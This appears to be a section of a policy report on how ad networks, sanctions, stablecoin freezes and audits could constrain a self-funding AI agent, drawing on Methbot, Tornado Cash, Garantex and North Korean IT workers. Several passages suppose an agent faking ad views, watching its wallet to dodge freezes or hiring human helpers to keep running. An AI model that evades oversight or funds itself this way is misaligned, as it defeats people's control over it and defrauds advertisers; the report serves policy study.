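Between September 2014 and 2016, Aleksandr Zhukov and several associates rented 2,000 servers and leased 765,000 internet addresses for the Methbot ad fraud, according to MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term*. Most of the fake views were of video ads, which paid better than other kinds (The Record (2021)). A related fraud called 3ve instead ran on a botnet, as ZeroAccess had.

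Estimates of Methbot's income differ widely. MediaPost reports that the infrastructure allowed the group to sell $3 million to $5 million of advertising a day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud* puts the total theft at more than $7 million. At $3 million a day, Methbot would have passed that total in three days, so the daily figure can't describe its usual income. The prosecutors' total is the safer guide, though they may have missed some of the money. Spread over two years and 2,000 servers, $7 million comes to about $5 per server per day.

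Advanced Television's *Jail term for digital ads fraudster* reports that Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds, more than $4.8 million, and that members of an advertising industry group helped expose the operation. A jury convicted him in May 2021. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million. This ended Zhukov's business, but roughly five years after the scheme, and these accounts do not establish whether other fraudsters took his place.

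### A public list of who may sell

In May 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, a trade body, introduced ads.txt to counter domain spoofing. A publisher places this text file at a fixed address on its website. Each line names an exchange that may sell the site's ad space, the account number there, and whether the publisher or a reseller controls the account. CNN's file in May 2019 listed Google, Rubicon and OpenX, among others. A buyer should refuse CNN ad space from an exchange that the file does not list.

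Bashir and colleagues collected these files 26 times between January 2018 and April 2019, starting with the 100,000 most popular websites. By the end, 20% of the top 100,000 had a file, as did 62% of those that sold ads by auction. Google had given publishers a strong reason to adopt the files when it announced that, by the end of 2018, buyers on its exchange would by default purchase only ad space that the files authorised.

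Most companies also obeyed the lists. The great majority of the auctioned ads in the sample came from authorised sellers, although some major exchanges bought from unauthorised ones. Spoofers could still impersonate any site that had no file. Publishers also made many mistakes, and 1,346 of the 2,381 seller domains they named did not lead to a working address.

None of this shows that spoofers lost money. Bashir and colleagues explain that they would have had to become a publisher or obtain an exchange's internal records to measure the effect on fraud. Spoofers may have earned less, or they may have switched to spoofing sites without ads.txt files or to ordinary click fraud, which ads.txt does not address.

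Ads.txt has a more basic limit as a remedy for other kinds of harm, because it protects a website's name regardless of the owner's conduct. A site full of invented news can publish an accurate file, and so can an AI agent that harasses people elsewhere.

The ads.txt file does make it easier to find out who pays such a site. A companion standard, sellers.json, requires each exchange to publish a list of everyone it may pay for advertising space (*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022)). *Before & After* (2024) explains that the account number in a site's ads.txt file should match one entry in the exchange's list. An investigator can therefore look up the payers in minutes, whereas tracing a spam pharmacy's bank required a test purchase.

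The lookup fails if several sites share an account number. This practice, known as pooling, resembles factoring in card payments. FORTH, a Greek research institute that tracks pooling, finds that some ad networks either willingly help with it or do not properly check how publishers use their account numbers.

Exclusion also depends on buyers and sellers respecting the lists, as *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) points out. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) cites research that found low adoption of these standards and serious misrepresentation, and concludes that the standards cannot prevent fraud without enforcement. An excluded site may therefore keep some of its income if even one exchange is careless about checking the lists.

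### What fake-news sites stand to lose

Bozarth and Budak (2021), in *Market Forces*, estimated what would happen if the leading advertising companies refused to serve fake-news sites. For 12 weeks in late 2019, their software visited 545 fake or low-quality news sites and about 1,200 traditional ones, and recorded which ad servers (the systems that deliver ads to a page) each used. They applied the label "fake" only to sites that invent stories or grossly distort the news. The low-quality group also included sites with conspiracy theories or misleading headlines.

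Fake sites relied heavily on a few reputable ad companies. When Bozarth and Budak weighted sites by number of visitors, the ten leading reputable ad servers delivered 61% of the advertising on fake sites (the paper's summary gives 67%). Google's servers alone delivered 48%.

Bozarth and Budak then assumed that a site becomes unprofitable if the share of ads it loses exceeds its profit margin. About half of the fake sites got more than a third of their ads from the ten servers. Since even the most profitable industries have average margins below 20%, they conclude that about half of the fake sites would become unprofitable. About 6.7% would lose all their advertising.

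This treats every cost as fixed, which is more reasonable for a website than it was for the spam pharmacies, because writing and hosting an article costs the same however many ads appear beside it. The assumed margin is doubtful, because a site that copies or invents its articles may spend far less than an ordinary business with the same income. The next table shows the effect on hypothetical sites that each earn $100 a month from advertising and lose half of it.

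| Monthly costs | Profit before | Profit after losing half the ads | Profit if new ads fill the space at half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85 | $15 | −$35 | −$10 |
| $40 | $60 | $10 | $35 |
| $5 | $95 | $45 | $70 |

The last column matters because a site that loses an advertising network can fill the space with other ads. On 44.6% of fake sites, most of the ads already came from servers that security services associate with malware, compared with 34.1% of traditional sites. Sites may earn less from these servers, since well-known brands avoid them.

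Bozarth and Budak estimate that the ten leading advertising firms' business with fake sites was worth only $24,500 to $28,600 a month in total, assuming $2.40 to $2.80 per thousand ad views. For low-quality sites the figure was about $1 million. The firms could therefore drop these sites at almost no cost to themselves. But with so little money involved, it is unclear how many owners were in it for profit. Almost 30% of the fake sites carried no advertising, although these drew only 7.5% of the visits to fake sites.

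All of this is a forecast. No company cut off the sites during the study, so nobody observed a fall in income or output. Between 40% and 60% of the fake sites on the original lists had already disappeared, some possibly because they lost their advertising. Bozarth and Budak could not check this, because Google does not publish the names of the sites it bans. They also warn that an owner who loses one site's advertising can start again under a new domain.

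### Creators with other sources of income

YouTube has long used the remedy that Bozarth and Budak propose. It shares advertising revenue with creators but withholds it from videos that break its rules, often while leaving the videos online. Hua, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube*, studied how creators earn money without YouTube's help. They searched the descriptions of 71 million videos for links to donation pages, products and cryptocurrency addresses. The videos came from about 136,000 channels with at least 10,000 subscribers each, and 61% of the channels had used at least one such link.

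The researchers also examined 479 channels from far-right and anti-feminist communities, which were more likely than most channels to lose advertising. They compared these fringe channels with others of similar age, subject, output and audience.

| Source of income outside YouTube | Fringe channels | Similar channels |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 68% | 56% |
| Donations through a website | 48% | 28% |
| The channel's own products | 17% | 11% |
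| Cryptocurrency donations | 11% | 2% |

Some creators earned substantial sums this way. Among the 97 fringe channels that linked to Patreon, a site where fans pay a regular subscription, the median total received was $5,540. Among the 58 that gave a Bitcoin or Ethereum address, it was $1,155. At $30 a day, the first sum would run the agent in the worked example for about six months, and the second for about five weeks.

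The comparison does not show that creators turned to donations because YouTube had cut them off. Hua and colleagues did not know which channels had lost advertising or when, and fringe channels may have more devoted audiences. The study therefore shows that replacement income was available, but not how much of a creator's lost income it replaced or whether the creator then made fewer videos.

Hua and colleagues also found that channels made an average of 63 videos in the year after adopting an outside source of income, compared with 44 for similar channels that had not adopted one. They do not claim that the new income source caused the difference. The money may have encouraged creators to make more videos, or creators who had decided to take the work more seriously may have started posting more often and added a donation link at the same time.

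Donations also depend on a few companies that could cut them off. Patreon, PayPal and Streamlabs accounted for 92% of the donation links, and Patreon has acted against some creators of problematic material. Smaller services that accept such creators do not always last. Hua and colleagues name five that were known for serving them, and only two were still online in April 2021. A determined campaign against a creator on YouTube could therefore target their donations too, but it would have to persuade several companies with different rules, and the creator could still accept donations in cryptocurrency.

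An AI agent may find it harder than a person to live on donations, since many fans give because they feel close to the creator. It is still possible, as the gifts to Truth Terminal showed.

### Websites and music made by AI

AI reduces the cost of filling a website, which moves the site's owner towards the bottom row of the table above. The blogging agent that Qu and colleagues describe earned about 10 cents a post from 2,000 posts. At Bozarth and Budak's rates, a news site would earn that much from about 40 ad views. No human writer could live on that, but an agent can make a profit if a post costs it less than 10 cents to write.

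A business of this kind depends on volume. A platform could weaken it without deciding who or what wrote each post, for example by paying only for posts that reach a minimum audience. That would work well if all 2,000 posts had about 40 readers each, but it would have little effect if a few popular posts earned nearly all the money. Beginners with small audiences would also lose income.

A platform could instead adopt a rule against mass-produced material, which it can enforce by judging the content without discovering who owns the account. But an agent can easily vary its style, which may be harder for a person who publishes repetitive work by hand. The rule would probably work best on a drifting agent, because its owner would notice that payments had stopped.

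Advertising is at most a sideline for the agent in the worked example. If its small website earns its $10 a day from about 4,000 ad views, exclusion from every ad network would cut the agent's income from $40 to $30 a day, exactly its running costs. The agent could keep running but could no longer save for a copy of itself. An agent whose only income was advertising would need between 11,000 and 12,500 ad views a day to break even, and exclusion would leave it with only its reserves.

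Such an agent might fake its audience. At ZeroAccess's rate of five cents a day per infected computer, it would need nearly 600 computers to make $30 a day, even if it kept everything that advertisers lost. At Methbot's rate, it would need six or seven servers, plus a few more to cover the cost of renting them. Both rates are old, and current defences may be better. Still, an advertising network that looks only for frauds on Methbot's scale could miss an agent that needs just $30 a day.

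Music streaming is open to similar fraud because services pay royalties according to the number of plays. Someone can upload AI-generated songs and have software play them repeatedly. If a service leaves such songs out of its recommendations, fewer people will hear them but the software will keep playing them, so the measure would hurt honest musicians who use AI more than fraudsters. Refusing to pay royalties for fake plays hurts fraudsters directly, provided the service can identify those plays.

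### Shopping agents and false clicks

Fake activity is harder to tell from real activity when honest people also use software to browse. ZeroAccess's automatic clicker ran a real browser, loaded a page, found the ad and followed the link to the advertiser's site. An AI agent that shops for its user may do the same from the user's own browser.

A shopping agent may buy something after clicking on an ad, whereas ZeroAccess's automatic clicks never led to a purchase. Smart pricing can use this difference without determining whether a visitor is human. Suppose that people click on ten ads for every purchase, while agents compare more shops and click on fifty. The share of clicks that lead to a purchase falls from 10% to 2%, so the network cuts the price of a click from $1 to 20 cents. The advertiser pays $10 per purchase in both cases, and an honest publisher loses nothing.

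This works only if the network can connect the purchase to the click. Pearce and colleagues explain that ad servers do this with cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. If an agent clicks on the ad in one browser and its user later buys the product in another, the network records a click without a sale. A site popular with shopping agents could then look much like one that buys traffic from a botnet, and lose income or even its account.

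Ads billed per view are a harder problem because, when an agent loads a page, the advertiser may pay for an ad that no person sees, even though nobody has cheated. A signature that identifies the agent, such as the one in Visa's protocol for merchants, would let the network avoid billing for those views. But publishers would then earn nothing from agents' visits, so they would have a reason to prefer agents that do not identify themselves.

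## Sanctions enforcement: legal, financial and blockchain records

Payment companies have a much stronger reason to obey sanctions than to look for click fraud. A bank that pays someone under US sanctions risks a fine, even if it did not know who the person was, whereas an advertising network earns a share of the income of any dishonest website it carries. The United States has acted against several targets that resemble AI agents in some respect. It has imposed sanctions on software that nobody can switch off and on crypto exchanges that reopened under new names, and it has pursued North Koreans who do remote programming jobs under false identities.

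### What a sanction requires

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. Its main legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). If the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets the government block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

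A bank that holds a listed customer's money must freeze it and report it to OFAC, and may not close the account and return the balance. The duty also covers companies at least half owned by listed parties, so banks check who owns their customers. OFAC can license exceptions, and a listed party can apply to be removed from the list.

Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a company that broke the rules without knowing it. The maximum fine is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A bank that is unsure about a customer therefore has good reason to refuse them, and some of the people refused have done nothing wrong.

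Most of these rules bind only Americans, companies in the United States and their foreign branches. But a foreign bank that knowingly provides significant services to certain listed parties can lose its accounts at US banks, which it needs for dollar payments. Farrell and Newman describe this kind of chokepoint.

If OFAC listed the owner of the agent in the worked example, the freelance marketplace would have to hold back the agent's $30 a day, the agent's bank would have to freeze its $200 reserve, and the cloud company and model supplier would have to refuse its business. The brand owners who complained about spam shops could stop only the agent's income. A sanction also blocks its spending and freezes its savings, so the owner could not keep paying the bills until the agent found new customers.

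Strict liability could also affect the owners of lawful agents. An agent that sells reports through x402 may sell one to a buyer on the sanctions list, since buyers need only a wallet. Its American owner would then have violated sanctions without knowing about the sale. This gives sellers a reason to use a facilitator that checks addresses against the list, as Coinbase's does.

### Tornado Cash before and after its listing

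Tornado Cash is a mixer, software that hides the path of cryptocurrency by pooling many people's deposits. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's own currency), into a smart contract and receives a secret code. Whoever has the code can later withdraw the same amount to a new address. The link between deposit and withdrawal is obvious if only one person has paid in, but with 1,000 depositors, an observer with no other clues has one chance in 1,000 of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit.

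The developers of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, released the software in 2019. The next year they gave up control of its main contracts in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and since then nobody has been able to change, remove or stop those contracts. North Korean hackers and people who wanted privacy for lawful reasons both used the mixer. In August 2022 OFAC added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, stating that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it.

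*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, compared the use of Tornado Cash before and after its sanctions listing, with data from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
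| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The drop was immediate, with no sign of it beforehand, so the listing very probably caused it. The contracts worked as before, but most users had relied on services around them. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges began blocking transactions with the mixer's addresses. It is harder to tell how much of the fall over the following 16 months was due to the sanctions, because the study does not compare the mixer with a similar one that OFAC did not sanction.

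Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Tornado Cash still worked as a privacy tool because three of its four ether pools held more on average after the listing than before. But the earlier average includes 2020, when the pools were still filling up. After the listing, withdrawals exceeded deposits by about 34 a week, so the pools together must have held fewer deposits at the end of 2023 than on the day of the listing. The pool for 100-ether deposits, which contained most of the money, lost the most. That loss matters to a thief with millions to hide, but an agent earning $40 a day could use the smallest pool, where the average balance grew.

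### One willing processor

A transfer on Ethereum takes effect when it becomes part of a block, a batch of transactions added to the ledger. Specialist firms called builders assemble most blocks. For each block, the system randomly picks a participant, called the proposer, who chooses among the builders' offers. Builders can leave out transactions that involve addresses on a sanctions list, and proposers can avoid builders who include them.

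In the first year after the listing, several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. On 17 August 2023 a federal district court upheld the listing, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89% of blocks were excluding these transactions. Brownworth and colleagues attribute the change to the clearer legal position. But prosecutors charged two of the mixer's developers on 23 August, which may have worried the builders just as much.

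Nearly all the remaining transactions went through one company, Titan Builder, which made 10.6% of blocks. The study's estimates imply that the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions fell by about an eighth overall, but by about two-thirds if Titan and one other builder are excluded. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a user who relied on a builder with a tenth of the market would wait about two minutes on average.

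The spammers' banks were about as concentrated as Ethereum's builders, but a pharmacy that lost its bank had to win approval from another. An Ethereum user doesn't need an account with a builder, so refusals by most builders achieve very little while even one still accepts the user's transactions. Brownworth and colleagues see the dependence on one company, Titan, as a weakness of the network, and Titan could have changed its policy. But a newcomer could then have taken its place, because anyone may become a builder.

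The researchers also found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees than other blocks, and inferred that the companies that processed these transactions acted on principle. The evidence for this is thin because the companies had other possible motives. An extra transaction can add to a builder's fees even if the block earns less than average, and not checking every address against a list saves effort.

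### A court rules on code that nobody controls

Six users of the mixer sued the Treasury. One had used it to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers' attention. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (opinion by Willett, 2024).

The argument depends on the meaning of "property", the only thing IEEPA allows the government to block. Judge Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone out of Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts, so the North Korean hackers could still collect their money while the sanctions were in force.

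The Treasury replied that its own definition of property includes contracts and services of any kind. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and that here a user deals only with code. He also rejected the claim that the code was a service, because a service involves human effort, and regarded it as a tool that people use to provide one. The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett wrote that a vending machine, by contrast, has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or destroy it.

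The decision is narrow. It leaves open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list, and it does not protect contracts that somebody can still alter. The law firm BCLP notes in *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* that many supposedly decentralised projects keep some control of this kind. Willett acknowledged that the result was inconvenient and invited Congress to update a law older than the modern internet.

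The US Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and a Texas court then barred the department from enforcing the old listing. But a Dutch court had already sentenced one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

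### Could OFAC sanction an agent without an owner?

The ruling would protect very little of an undirected agent, even though the agent may seem to be in the same position as the mixer. The agent runs on a computer whose owner can unplug it, as with the vending machine. A person can also own the coins in its wallet, whether or not anyone currently does. Only a part of the agent that was an unchangeable smart contract would clearly fall under Willett's reasoning.

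Another obstacle is that IEEPA requires a foreign country or national to have an interest in the property. A foreigner who runs an agent for profit clearly has one. For an undirected agent, a foreign interest is hard to identify, since software has no nationality. OFAC could try to list the agent itself as an entity, but its definition of that word describes companies, groups and other organisations. The court left undecided whether Tornado Cash was an entity, even though its token holders could vote on some of its affairs. IEEPA also covers only threats that come largely from abroad, which would exclude an agent that an American released to harass other Americans.

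Prosecutors could still use other laws to take the money. In the US, they can bring a forfeiture case against the proceeds of a crime, with the money itself as the defendant, and anyone who wants it back must claim it in court. An undirected agent has nobody to make that claim. The agent would be difficult to sanction, but its money would be comparatively easy to confiscate, provided that investigators can find the wallet and a company is able to freeze the funds.

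The cases against Pertsev and Storm suggest that prosecutors would also look for whoever released the agent. Prosecuting that person may deter other developers, but it would not stop an agent that is already running.

### Garantex and its successor

Garantex, a crypto exchange that served mainly Russian customers, kept operating for almost three years after OFAC sanctioned it in April 2022. According to TRM Labs' *Grinex Emerges as Likely Garantex Rebrand*, it accounted for 70% of cryptocurrency volume linked to sanctioned parties in that time.

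Garantex kept operating for three years after its sanctions listing. On 6 March 2025 Tether, the company that issues the stablecoin USDT, froze about $28 million held at the exchange, which then suspended its business. An international police operation targeted Garantex at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much the freeze achieved alone.

The owners seem to have prepared for the shutdown. TRM Labs' *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token* reports that a new exchange, Grinex, registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, and that Garantex's Telegram channels began promoting it within days of the shutdown. *Same Garantex, Different Sauce* (Syrotin, 2025) found that customers' balances also moved to Grinex. Grinex denies any connection to Garantex, but Transparency International Russia's *Garantex successors* describes a network that changed its names while keeping the same people's roles,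 groups of wallets and transfer routes. Two rival exchanges, ABCEX and Rapira, also grew that month.

OFAC listed Grinex on 14 August 2025, together with related companies and the firm behind A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble. The US government also offered $5 million for information leading to the arrest of a Garantex administrator, according to ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025). The European Union and Britain later took their own measures, which the Polish think tank PISM lists in *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*.

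The best figures on what happened next come from the blockchain analysis company Global Ledger. *Grinex Processed $16.54B Before Suspension* (Sypalo, 2026) gives totals of $7.3 billion before the listing and $9.25 billion in the eight months after it. The table converts these totals to monthly averages, taking the period before the listing as about five and a half months.

| Monthly volume | Before the listing | After the listing | Change |
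|---|---|---|---|
| To and from centralised exchanges | $650 million | $170 million | −74% |
| All other transfers | $680 million | $990 million | +46% |
| Total | $1,330 million | $1,160 million | −13% |

Centralised exchanges, which are companies such as Coinbase that hold their customers' coins, faced the greatest risk from breaking the sanctions. Their business with Grinex fell by about three-quarters. Much of it was clearly displaced to other transfers, whose growth made up for roughly 65% of the loss.

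The 13% fall probably understates the damage. Grinex was new when OFAC listed it, and if it was still growing, its average for the first months was lower than its level by August. Sypalo also notes that most of the trading in A7A5 was wash trading, in which the same people trade with each other to create the appearance of activity. If such trades account for much of the growth in the second row, Grinex replaced less real business than the table suggests.

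The crypto exchange Grinex shut in April 2026 after a hacker emptied many of its wallets, not because of sanctions. DL News' *How crypto exchange Grinex shuttering poses ‘serious damage’* quotes the head of a crypto recovery firm, who thought the closure would hurt Russian businesses because they had relied on Grinex to turn roubles into money they could use abroad. In July 2026 PISM judged that crypto sanctions against Russia had achieved moderate results, disrupting some networks while others adapted quickly.

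Garantex's customers had a strong reason to follow it, because sanctions had left many of them with few other ways to pay foreigners. The buyers of an agent's market reports could go to another seller. An agent might find it easier than Garantex to prepare a replacement account, but it would have more trouble keeping its customers.

### What blockchain tracing counts and misses

An investigator who can connect one blockchain address to a person or company can follow that address's payments and often identify other addresses with the same owner. The blockchain records exact amounts and times, but who owns an address is the analyst's judgement, and outsiders find this the hardest part to check.

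Totals also depend on what the analyst adds up. Sypalo's $16.54 billion combines money entering and leaving Grinex, so a customer who deposits $100 and later withdraws it adds $200. Customers therefore brought in closer to $8 billion. DL News associates Grinex with nearly $100 billion of volume in A7A5 alone in 2025, about 18 times what Sypalo counted in that token over the exchange's whole life, so the two must be measuring different things. Estimates of the theft that closed Grinex also differ. The exchange put its loss at $13.1 million, while Sypalo's article gives both $19.38 million and $25.37 million.

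Trades between two customers of the same exchange may never appear on a blockchain, because the exchange only updates its own books. Cash payments and bank transfers don't appear there either. Blockchains also don't record where users live, so Brownworth and colleagues could not tell how many of Tornado Cash's remaining users were Americans breaking the law rather than foreigners to whom the ban did not apply.

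A token's issuer can also interrupt the transaction trail. Protos' *Has Garantex-linked Grinex dodged sanctions to move $6 billion?* describes Financial Times research on how A7A5 tokens worth more than $400 million disappeared from wallets linked to Grinex and reappeared as newly issued tokens. Western issuers use the same kind of control over their tokens to help the police.

Even a complete record of an AI agent's wallet would not reveal what the agent did to earn the money.

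### Stablecoin freezes

By AMLBot's count, Tether froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses between 2023 and 2025, roughly thirty times the $109 million that Circle has blocked. Part of the difference is policy, since Tether often acts at the request of the police, while Circle generally waits for a legal order. But Tether's currency, USDT, is also larger than Circle's and more popular with criminals.

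Even an issuer that is willing to freeze funds can be slow to do it. Tether has required one authorised person to propose a freeze on the public blockchain and others to then approve it. This prevents a single employee or stolen key from freezing someone's money, but it also lets the target see the proposal and move the money before the freeze takes effect. In May 2025 AMLBot calculated that owners had moved about $78 million out of their wallets between proposal and approval since 2017. In one case, approval came 44 minutes after the proposal.

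The $78 million is only about 2% of what Tether froze between 2023 and 2025, so the warning usually came too late to help or went unnoticed. But that figure excludes everything thieves moved before anybody proposed a freeze. A program that monitors its own address around the clock would also be more likely than a person to detect the warning in time.

Tether froze $28 million at Garantex, little more than Grinex soon received in a day. A freeze would be much more serious for a small agent with one wallet, since it would trap the agent's whole reserve and any later payments to the same address.

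### The freezing duties in the GENIUS Act

At present, Circle and Tether can largely decide for themselves how to use this power. When the GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, the issuers it licenses will have to obey lawful orders from courts and federal agencies to freeze, seize or destroy tokens.

Regulators are issuing the detailed rules in stages. The OCC's final rule of October covers matters such as reserves and redemption but not money laundering or sanctions, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The OCC had proposed a separate rule on those subjects in June, in *GENIUS Act* (2026).

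The most important text on freezing is the Treasury Department's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), proposed in April. It would require an issuer's controls to work on tokens that belong to people who have never dealt with the issuer. This is essential because issuers sell mainly to large institutions, and most crime happens after the tokens have changed hands.

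The law firm Morrison Foerster analyses the proposal in *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). If a listed person uses an issuer's smart contract to trade, the Treasury would treat the issuer as providing that person with a service, and the issuer would have to block the tokens. An issuer without an effective sanctions programme could face a fine of up to $100,000 a day, plus up to another $100,000 a day if it knew or should have known of the failure. The rule would take effect 12 months after the final version appears, so these duties would start well after the Act itself.

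Morrison Foerster points out, however, that under the proposal stablecoin issuers would not have to judge whether each transfer between strangers is lawful, or report suspicious ones. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that regulators also want to limit identity checks to an issuer's direct customers, because they consider it unfeasible to check every holder.

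An agent that receives USDC through x402 is never Circle's direct customer. Under these proposals, Circle would not know who controls the agent's wallet and would have no duty to find out. The proposals would make freezes more dependable once someone else has identified the wallet and proved a legal case. They would not help against an agent whose conduct is harmful but legal.

Exchanges may take on more of this work. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the Treasury proposed in August 2026 to extend liability under the Act to exchanges, and that the plan raises new questions about stablecoins issued abroad. Those could include USDT, since Tether has its headquarters in El Salvador. Stricter rules for US issuers would give anyone who fears a freeze a reason to prefer a foreign token, though USDT would so far have been a poor choice for avoiding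 one.

### North Korean workers with borrowed identities

North Korean IT workers are the closest human parallel to an AI agent that earns money under a false identity. Several thousand of them work remotely as programmers for foreign companies, many of them American, under stolen or borrowed names, and most of their pay goes to a government under sanctions. In 2024 a United Nations panel of experts repeated an estimate that they bring in $250 million to $600 million a year, a wide range that reflects how little people outside North Korea know about these earnings.

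The workers depend on helpers such as Christina Chapman. She took in the laptops that companies sent to their new employees and kept them running at her home in Arizona, so that the workers abroad appeared to be in the United States. She also received their wages and passed the money on. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

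Ordinary identity checks often fail against this method because the names belong to real people with clean records. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 hired one of the workers after four video interviews and a background check. The company's security software sent an alert when his new laptop started to load malware. He might have kept the job much longer if he had just done the work.

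In a 2022 advisory, the US government told payment companies and freelance marketplaces to look for accounts logged into from several countries within a short time, and for frequent transfers to bank accounts in China. Similar patterns might reveal one operator behind many agents' accounts, but they would be less useful for detecting a single agent that always works from the same rented server.

Prosecutors have recovered only part of the money. They seized about $1.5 million in 2022 and 2023, and in June 2025 they asked a court for another $7.74 million in cryptocurrency, some of which the workers had earned in stablecoins. Together these sums are less than 4% of one year's income at the low end of the UN's range, although there have been other seizures. Later that month the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" like Chapman's in 16 states. The scheme was still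 large enough to need a nationwide operation three years after the advisory.

North Korea's worker scheme has lasted partly because the government backs it. A worker who loses a job can apply for another under a different name, and the country has few better ways to earn foreign currency. An AI agent with a similar sponsor would be about as persistent.

An agent also needs less help than the workers do if it avoids ordinary employment, because it can sell code through a marketplace without an interview or a company laptop. If its customers insist on an employee with a name and address, it needs someone like Chapman. The agent in the worked example has a surplus of $10 a day, or $3,650 a year, which is little to offer a person who risks years in prison.

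## Revenue audits: experiments and reporting data

The companies that unknowingly hired North Korean programmers through Christina Chapman reported much of the pay to the US tax authorities, but under the names of the people whose identities the workers had used. A revenue audit checks declared income against such reports, so errors like this can defeat it. An audit also does not itself stop any money, so it constrains an AI agent only if somebody acts on the findings or if the prospect of an audit changes what the agent or its owner does. The evidence on both points comes from taxpayers and criminals, not from AI agents.

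### Random audits in Denmark

The strongest evidence that audits change behaviour comes from an experiment that economists ran with the Danish tax authority. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment, which used a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year they sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, warning some that an audit was certain and others that the chance was one in two. Because the groups were chosen at random, any large difference in what they later declared must have come from the audits and the letters.

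Danish employers, banks and pension funds send their figures straight to the tax authority, which is called third-party reporting. The authority learns of other income, such as most self-employment profits, only if the taxpayer declares it. The auditors found that people had hidden about 0.3% of the income covered by third-party reporting and roughly 40% of other income. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income.

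The audits and the letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected income that third parties had already reported.

The standard economic model of evasion, in which people hide income when they expect to gain by it, can explain this pattern. Suppose the tax on a hidden sum is $1,000, and anyone caught must pay it plus a $1,000 fine. Compared with reporting the money, hiding it gains $1,000 if undetected and loses $1,000 if detected, so people expect to gain whenever the chance of detection is below one half. An employer's report brings that chance close to certainty, so a threatening letter can raise it only slightly. Someone whose income nobody else reports may face a chance of one in a hundred.

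The auditors probably missed some evasion of both kinds. If an employer and a worker agree to keep cash wages off the books, the employer's report will match the worker's return. An agent and its buyers could hide their payments in the same way if both preferred secrecy.

A more serious limit is that the experiment measured how much income people declared, not how they earned it. A plumber who declares more after an audit may be doing the same jobs as before. If audits worked as well on the owners of AI agents, the owners would declare more of the agents' income, but an agent that earned money by harming people could continue until somebody used that information against it.

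US figures show a similar pattern. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that people misreport 1% of income when a third party reports it and withholds the tax, 6% when a third party reports it but withholds little or nothing, and 55% when there is little or no third-party reporting, as with most sole proprietors. These figures don't come from an experiment, so some of the difference may arise because people who run their own businesses differ from people who take jobs.

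The estimates also rest on old data, from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. The IRS assumes that taxpayers' behaviour has not changed since then when it projects that Americans will eventually pay 86.9% of the tax due for 2022. The Tax Adviser's *Projected tax gap jumps to $688 billion for tax year 2021* adds that the projections leave out emerging issues such as digital assets, because examiners need time to learn how to find the evasion. The projections therefore cannot be used to estimate how much stablecoin income goes undeclared.

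### What becomes of suspicious-activity reports

Money-laundering laws rely on a different kind of third-party report. A US bank that notices a payment with no apparent lawful purpose must send a suspicious-activity report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million of these reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022.

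It is hard to tell how many of these reports anyone uses. People under investigation in five FBI programmes, including those on complex financial crime and international terrorism, appeared in about 20,000 of the year's reports, or 0.4% of the total. The share used must be higher, since 464 agencies can search the database and an old report may become useful years later.

FinCEN's figures for the IRS's criminal investigators are more informative. In 88.6% of the cases they opened, the main subject already appeared in at least one report from a financial institution, either of suspicious activity or, routinely, of a large cash payment. But the reports mostly add detail to cases that start in some other way. Only 11.7% of investigations began with a report, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious-activity report.

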